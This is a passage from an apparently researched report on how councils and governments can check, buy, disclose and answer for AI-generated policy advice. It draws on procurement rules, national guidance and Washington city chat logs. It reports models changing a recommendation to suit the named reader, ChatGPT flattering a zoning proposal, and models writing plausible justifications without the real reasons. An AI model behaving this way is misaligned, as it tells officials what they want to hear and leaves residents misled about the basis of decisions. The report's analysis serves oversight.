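If the record takes the owner 45 minutes and the check takes another 30, an office that writes 40 such briefs a year would spend 50 hours on records and checks, plus the time for testing prompts and calling taxi firms. That time is reasonable for a decision about a bus route that will run for years, but not for a letter explaining a decision the council has already made, so the scope test in step 1 excludes such letters.

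The time a model saves will not automatically go to checking. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public-sector workers in several countries, warns that rising expectations may be absorbing the gains. If managers respond to faster drafting by asking for more briefs, checking will be the first task dropped. Helming and Marsh therefore want work plans to include time for checking from the start. The survey also found that frontline staff use these tools at least as much as their colleagues but know less about the rules. It recommends giving guidance through supervisors and training as well as publishing it.

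Marsh asks whether documentation changes behaviour or only creates paperwork, and concludes that it depends on whether anyone uses the records. An official could fill in all the entries above without changing their mind about anything, or ask the chatbot to fill them in. The checker should therefore test one or two entries, for instance by asking to see the prompt that produced a different recommendation. It is a warning sign if the records show that nothing changed in brief after brief.

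The shortage of qualified checkers is probably the most serious problem. A model writes about drainage and pensions in the same confident tone, so a checker who does not know the subject may judge the advice by how convincing it sounds. The caseworkers studied by Gosciak and colleagues had about four years' experience on average and still could not tell a good chatbot from a poor one, so seniority alone is weak protection. Helming and Marsh recommend sending the work to someone who knows the subject or, if that is impossible, stating how the office checked each claim that influenced the recommendation. A small council could share a checker with its neighbours.

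Training may help, though the evidence is indirect. *Training Minds, Shaping Policies* reports a randomised trial with public officials in Latin America and the Caribbean. Officials who took a short test after an online course in behavioural economics scored 0.87 standard deviations higher than those who took the test before the course. The test measured reasoning and knowledge, and did not involve checking a model's advice.

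### Trying the procedure out

The seven steps are reasoned from evidence about bias, framing and oversight, but no published trial appears to have tested whether they work. In the BIT trial, a chatbot that encouraged people to reflect did not significantly reduce any of the four biases, which is a reason to doubt that the steps will work. The procedure also includes outside facts and a second person, but nobody has measured how much these add.

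*Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva et al., 2026) describes a planned trial, registered in Sri Lanka, to test whether an AI tool helps government officials use more evidence in making policy. The trial is due to end in January 2028. The OECD's *Generative AI experimentation in government* recommends structured experiments before governments introduce such tools widely.

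A group of councils could test the seven steps. They could prepare briefs in which a model's advice leaves out one important local fact, then randomly assign each brief to the full procedure or to an ordinary check. They would measure how often officials find the missing fact and how long they take. If officials found it in 30% of briefs with an ordinary check and 60% with the full procedure, a trial with 42 briefs in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

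The organisers should not let staff choose their own task. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a trial at Ireland's central bank in which most participants got the task they preferred. Data specialists tended to choose the data task, which may explain why even those working without AI scored well on it. If careful officials volunteered for the seven steps, the procedure could look effective because of who used it.

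## Rules for cities and governments: buying, disclosing and answering for AI advice

A brief's owner and checker can challenge the model's advice on that brief, but by then their employer has chosen the model, signed the contract and perhaps added standing instructions that neither has seen. Those choices affect every brief the office writes, so a public body needs rules about who makes them, what the vendor must disclose, which records the public can see and who answers for the result.

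### Choosing the model and its standing instructions

Staff often start using a model before their employer has chosen one. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) reports that "early adopters" in Everett, Washington, began trying ChatGPT on their own initiative. The city paid for four subscriptions, and other staff used the free version. By August 2025, the city was telling staff to use Microsoft Copilot and to apply for an exemption to use anything else.

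Everett gave security and compatibility as its reasons. Both matter, but neither concerns the quality of the advice, and vendors' models differ in what they recommend. Before a city commits to a model, someone responsible for policy should see how the models under consideration answer a sample of the city's own questions.

A policy manager, as well as the IT department, should approve any standing instructions the city adds. The city can publish these instructions at any time, but it needs the vendor's agreement to see the vendor's own.

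### US federal rules on political neutrality

The US federal government has made political neutrality a condition of buying a language model. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply an executive order from July 2025 called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, and the memo sets two principles:

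- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan, and developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to write these principles into their purchasing policies. The memo exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the Office extends it.

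The second principle is narrower than its name suggests because it forbids only judgements that developers build in on purpose. A preference for the existing policy or for the first option listed may be an accident of training, in which case the principle doesn't cover it. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a stricter contract clause, which bars default answers from promoting any "political party, ideology, or viewpoint". That would rule out a recommendation to charge drivers, since it promotes a viewpoint. The safest way for a vendor to comply would be to supply a model that rarely makes recommendations, but this would not make the model's choice of objections neutral.

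The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has since retreated from this language. Its own clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding ideological judgements, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model put accuracy and objectivity first. In August, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others had objected to parts of the earlier draft, including the neutrality terms.

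The government kept the right to test models for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and to suspend a model at any time. Vendors promise less than before, but they can't know in advance what would count as a failure. The wording could change again, because GSA issued the clause as a temporary departure from its regulations and formal rulemaking will follow. The clause governs GSA's contracts and does not cancel Vought's memo.

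In a separate proposal in July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, drafted a policy statement warning that AI companies may deceive consumers if they steer answers towards undisclosed ideological aims. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the draft singled out Colorado's AI law, on the grounds that a company might distort its model's answers to comply with it. In its announcement, the FTC argued that federal regulation overrides such a law where the two conflict.

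The consultation closed on 31 July. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, and others urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which answers are accurate enough. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed that the state laws raise free-speech issues but asked the FTC to show restraint about its own powers. The FTC did not say whether or when it would issue a final statement, and it does not seem to have issued one.

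Even a final version would address how companies treat consumers, not which models a city may buy. It could still affect the advice a city gets if a vendor changed its model to satisfy the FTC or a state. Vought's memo lets federal agencies ask about changes made to comply with any government other than the federal one. A city could ask about those changes and any made to satisfy the FTC.

### What a contract can require

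The Department of Energy's clause is a useful starting point for a city's lawyers because it is short and covers most of what an office needs to know about a model. The last column of the table lists suggested changes for a city that uses models for policy advice.

| Subject | What the Department of Energy requires | What a city could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| New versions | Advance written notice of important changes likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety | Notice of every new version, and 30 days' access to the old one for comparison |
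| Standing instructions | On request, enough information to describe those that affect the model's behaviour | The full text, and any later changes to it |
| Tests | Regular bias tests, with summary results on request | Tests on the city's own questions, with every answer supplied |
| Another company's model | On request, a report on how the vendor has altered it | The same report before the city signs |
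| Logs | Tools to record and audit how staff use the model | Logs that staff can export by project |
| Failure to comply | A deadline to fix the problem, then withheld payment, suspension or termination | A right to leave without penalty if a new version gives very different advice |

The clause mentions "prompt-pair" tests, which compare a model's answers to two matching questions. The city should specify pairs that ask for advice from opposite leanings, because pairs that only ask for each side's arguments would miss the slant that Pradhan and colleagues found.

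Notice of every new version is worth the extra messages. GSA's clause requires vendors to report a change within seven days, but only if it materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the answers worse, and the vendor judges what is material. A vendor that looked only at average scores could in good faith have failed to report the change that Timoneda found between two versions of Grok.

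Cities should also decide whether their rules cover ordinary office software. The Department of Energy cites Microsoft Office as a product that may be exempt because AI is a minor part of it. GSA's clause covers document tools if a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. GSA's approach suits policy advice better because an official can ask for a recommendation from inside a word processor.

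According to the same alert, GSA's clause overrides any conflicting terms that users accept by clicking a button. A city should copy that provision. Otherwise, an employee could weaken the city's negotiated terms by accepting an online agreement.

A contract can't make a seller disclose information it doesn't have. Vought points out that agencies often buy through resellers, in which case what they learn depends on whether the model's developer will cooperate. Before signing with a reseller, a town should ask which documents the developer will provide.

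### What national guidance asks of officials

Guidance for staff covers matters that a contract cannot, such as how officials word their questions and check the answers. Marsh reviewed the guidance in three countries and found that it usually endorses oversight without explaining how to carry it out.

- The German federal guidelines advise officials to explore several prompts for a task. They call for "traceable results" and human oversight, but leave each authority to decide which steps can use AI without making the results untraceable.
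- The UK's AI Playbook requires "meaningful human control at the right stages" and tells officials to review and validate what the AI produces. As Marsh notes, this assumes that the reviewer can identify what the AI contributed.
- The Swiss federal government's AI competence network, CNAI, states that officials "must be able to justify at all times" any decision based on results from generative AI.

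In the town choosing between taxi vouchers, an evening bus and a cycle lane, a manager who skims the brief and corrects one figure could claim to have reviewed it, as the UK wording requires. If the town followed the German advice, it would probably find that the recommendation changes when the prompt names the climate committee. Under the Swiss rule, someone would have to explain why the town prefers vouchers to the lane, which requires saying what the town is trying to achieve.

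Of the three rules, the Swiss one is the hardest to satisfy by skimming, but an official could still have a model write the justification. The models that explained Romanian bills produced respectable reasons without access to the real ones. A manager can reduce this risk by asking the official for the reasons in conversation. The German advice on prompts would complement the Swiss rule, because an official who has seen the answer change with the prompt is better prepared to justify relying on it.

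Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act also requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure that their staff have sufficient AI literacy. When Marsh wrote in April 2026, a proposed amendment called the Digital Omnibus would have removed this duty from organisations and had the member states and the European Commission promote AI literacy in general instead. Public bodies in the EU should check the current text of Article 4 before they plan their training. Staff who check AI advice need training whatever the law requires, and an hour spent watching a recommendation reverse would probably teach them more than a lecture on how models work.

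### The chat logs from Bellingham and Everett

Two news organisations in Washington State, KNKX and Cascade PBS, asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of their ChatGPT logs. They received thousands of pages, and Bellingham and Everett responded fastest and most fully. Most of the conversations were about mundane tasks, such as formatting spreadsheets or softening the tone of an email, but some were requests to research policy, give feedback on it or summarise public comments.

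In one case, Everett had asked residents to comment on its draft comprehensive plan, which guides the city's future development. ChatGPT put 29 of the comments into a "high growth" category and reported significant concerns about the pace of development. The employee had read the comments and replied that they generally supported more housing. Without that check, officials could have been told the opposite of what residents wrote. The log shows the mistake and the correction, which a reader could not have found in the finished plan.

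Another employee asked about a proposed zoning policy for a low-income neighbourhood, and ChatGPT praised it as "thoughtfully designed". These logs predate current models, so they are weak evidence of how often such errors occur now, but they are one of the few records of what officials ask.

Under state guidance, governments should label AI-generated documents. The city of Everett told staff in July 2024 to label any AI-generated material it released externally for policy decisions. None of the records the journalists reviewed disclosed the use of AI. One was a letter in which Everett's mayor, Cassie Franklin, urged a member of Congress to co-sponsor a bill on police drones. ChatGPT had written the whole letter from a three-sentence prompt.

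Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, doubts that labels will be necessary once AI is everywhere. Her objection is fair for a label that reads only "AI used", which would soon appear on everything and be uninformative. It is less convincing for the drone letter, because the recipient would have assumed that the arguments came from the city. A label such as "ChatGPT wrote the arguments in this letter" would be worth reading, and it fits the CRAFT principle of disclosing more the larger a model's role is.

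The logs contained no chats by elected officials. As mayor, Lund had used ChatGPT and Claude without logging in, so nothing was saved. Washington law requires officials to keep most kinds of records. Lund maintains that this work was "transitory", and now makes sure to log in. A city can preserve these chats by requiring staff and elected officials to ask policy questions only through accounts that save their history.

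### Requests for ministers' prompts

Journalists and campaigners have had less success with ministers. Peter Kyle's seven questions are still the best-known release. The UK government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious", a legal ground for refusing requests that impose an unjustified burden. In Germany, the digital ministry had said that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used chatbots in an official capacity, and the research ministry gave Marsh much the same answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär. The Chancellery's reply was overdue in April 2026. Marsh had found no successful request of this kind in Germany or Switzerland.

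The main reason to release prompts is that a prompt can determine the recommendation. If a council paper recommends a cycle lane, residents can check its facts, but they would need to see the prompt to learn that the official had asked for a briefing for the climate committee. Releasing prompts can also expose misuse. One of the Washington employees gave ChatGPT a link to the campaign website of their boss's political opponent and asked for arguments against voting for the opponent.

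However, officials need some privacy to try out bad ideas and admit to problems. A Bellingham employee told ChatGPT about having trouble persuading the city to fund climate action, and asked what to do. Employees who expect such questions to appear in a newspaper may stop asking them, or ask them on a personal phone, where the city keeps no record. The logs also contain private information about other people, as when a manager asks how to help an employee with ADHD. Cities redacted some chats for security, including computer code for tracking homeless encampments and details of a police investigation.

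These arguments apply to different prompts, so a city can release some and withhold others. It could keep the full history and publish, with each decision, the prompts whose answers it used, the standing instructions and the model version. It could withhold exploratory chats while the decision is pending, then treat requests for them like requests for any other internal advice, as far as local law allows.

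One weakness is that the official would decide which prompts had been "used", so the checker should be able to read the whole history and confirm the selection. Keeping the prompts for each decision together would also make narrow requests easier to answer and harder to dismiss as a burden.

### Who answers for the decision

Under the Department of Energy's clause, the vendor acknowledges that outputs are "advisory only" and may not present them as a replacement for human judgement in government decisions with legal or other significant effects. This discourages exaggerated sales claims, but it also leaves the public body responsible if it follows bad advice. That seems right, because a vendor cannot know about a covenant on the Market Street car park. The vendor should still answer for what it controls, such as an unannounced change of version or a misleading test result.

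Responsibility can also become unclear inside the public body. Everett's council approved updates to the comprehensive plan that included large paragraphs of ChatGPT's text and analysis. Franklin was not worried, because "there are so many people overseeing that document". The published plan appears to contain no factual errors, so the review may have worked well. But each reviewer could have checked the figures and assumed that someone else had questioned the goals.

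A named owner solves part of this problem by answering for the facts, tests and options in the paper. The council is responsible for ranking the goals, and should vote on the ranking explicitly when the models' advice depends on it. Residents can then ask the owner why nobody called the taxi firms if the vouchers fail because the town has too few wheelchair taxis. If the vouchers work but residents would rather have had fewer cars on the road, they can raise that with the councillors who chose the goal.

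### Prompts written by residents

Vendors and officials usually write the instructions that shape a model's advice. Mushkani (2025), in *Prompt Commons*, tested whether residents could write them instead. In Montreal, organisations for disabled people, immigrants, older people, women, LGBTQ+ people and neighbourhoods took part, along with urban practitioners and a cultural institution. They wrote 443 prompts about urban scenes and values, such as accessibility and safety. Rewording and expansion brought the total to 3,317. The design labels every prompt with the group that wrote it, where it applies, the value it promotes and how it has changed.

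Mushkani compared three ways of running the collection. In the open version, anyone with an account could contribute, subject to spam and safety checks. In the curated version, maintainers applied quotas for groups and topics. The third version added a veto that let organisations flag a harmful output and have the prompt behind it set aside for review.

A model then used these prompts to choose between a left-leaning option, a right-leaning option and a neutral compromise on disputed questions about transport and public space. It chose the compromise 24% of the time with a strongly opinionated prompt written by one author, and 48–52% of the time with prompts from the three versions of the collection. Combining prompts from several groups and asking for a compromise gave 51%.

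The comparison was likely to favour the collection, because Mushkani deliberately made the single author's prompt opinionated. The study didn't test the bare question, so we can't tell whether the residents' prompts made the model more neutral or the single author's prompt made it less so. The single author's prompt produced left-leaning and right-leaning answers equally often (38% each), which suggests that it made the model more decisive without pushing it towards one political side. The study used one unnamed model and a small set of questions.

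The number of compromises is a doubtful measure of success. A bus lane that covers half the route and stops before the worst junction is a compromise between drivers and passengers, but it may help neither. The middle option also depends on the proposals on either side, so if one becomes more extreme, the "neutral" answer moves towards it. Mushkani acknowledges that too much neutrality can prevent action, and suggests a clearly labelled "decisiveness mode" for urgent tasks.

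Residents' satisfaction is a more relevant measure, though the study used only a light procedure to measure it. Reviewers from six groups rated the single author's prompt 4.35 out of 7 on average, the curated prompts 4.92 and those with the veto 5.48. The groups' averages were closer together with the curated prompts than with the single author's. The open, curated and veto versions produced similar shares of compromises, so the quotas and the veto seem to have mattered more for whether people felt the advice suited them than for how often it was a compromise.

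The veto also appeared to cut the average response time to harmful outputs from 30.5 hours in the open version to 5.6 hours. But these times come from a made-up log of 50 incidents for each version, so they don't show how quickly real volunteers would respond. References to LGBTQ+ and Indigenous people appeared in only about 1% of the collection's prompts.

A city could adopt the labels without relying on any of these results. If a prompt is marked "written by a disability group, promotes accessibility", officials can see whose priorities it contains, which they cannot do with an ordinary standing instruction. The city would still need to decide when to use that prompt and what to weigh against it.

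### What small municipalities could share

A town with six office staff can't test every new version of a model and has little bargaining power with vendors. Municipal associations already share advice on prompts. The Florida League of Cities' *Prompt Hygiene* tells city staff to name the audience, give the AI a role, supply source material and check every output against the original documents. Most of its examples involve communication, such as a newsletter item on a parking ordinance, where naming the audience is harmless.

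The same habit is riskier when staff want a recommendation, because the model may change its advice to suit the named reader. The guide doesn't suggest checking for this, but an association could add a line to its checklist: "If you are asking what the city should do, ask again without naming the audience."

Towns can share testing more easily than prompts. Suppose an association keeps 30 common policy questions, each worded in two ways that lean in opposite directions, and runs each wording five times on every new version of a model. That produces 300 answers, which take five hours to read at a minute each. If 50 towns did the same work separately, it would take them 250 hours in total. Each town could then add five questions of its own and check the answers in less than an hour.

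The association could publish the results along with each model's tendencies, for example that one tends to recommend selling public land. It should keep some of the questions private, because a vendor that knew them all could train its model to do well on them. It could also negotiate one contract for all its members that includes the version notices and standing instructions a single town would struggle to obtain.

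A town can't learn from a shared test what its residents want or whether its bus company has enough drivers. Towns that share prompts may also reach similar conclusions because of the prompts. An association that distributes a prompt should therefore record which towns used it, so that a council can see when its neighbours agree because they used the same prompt.
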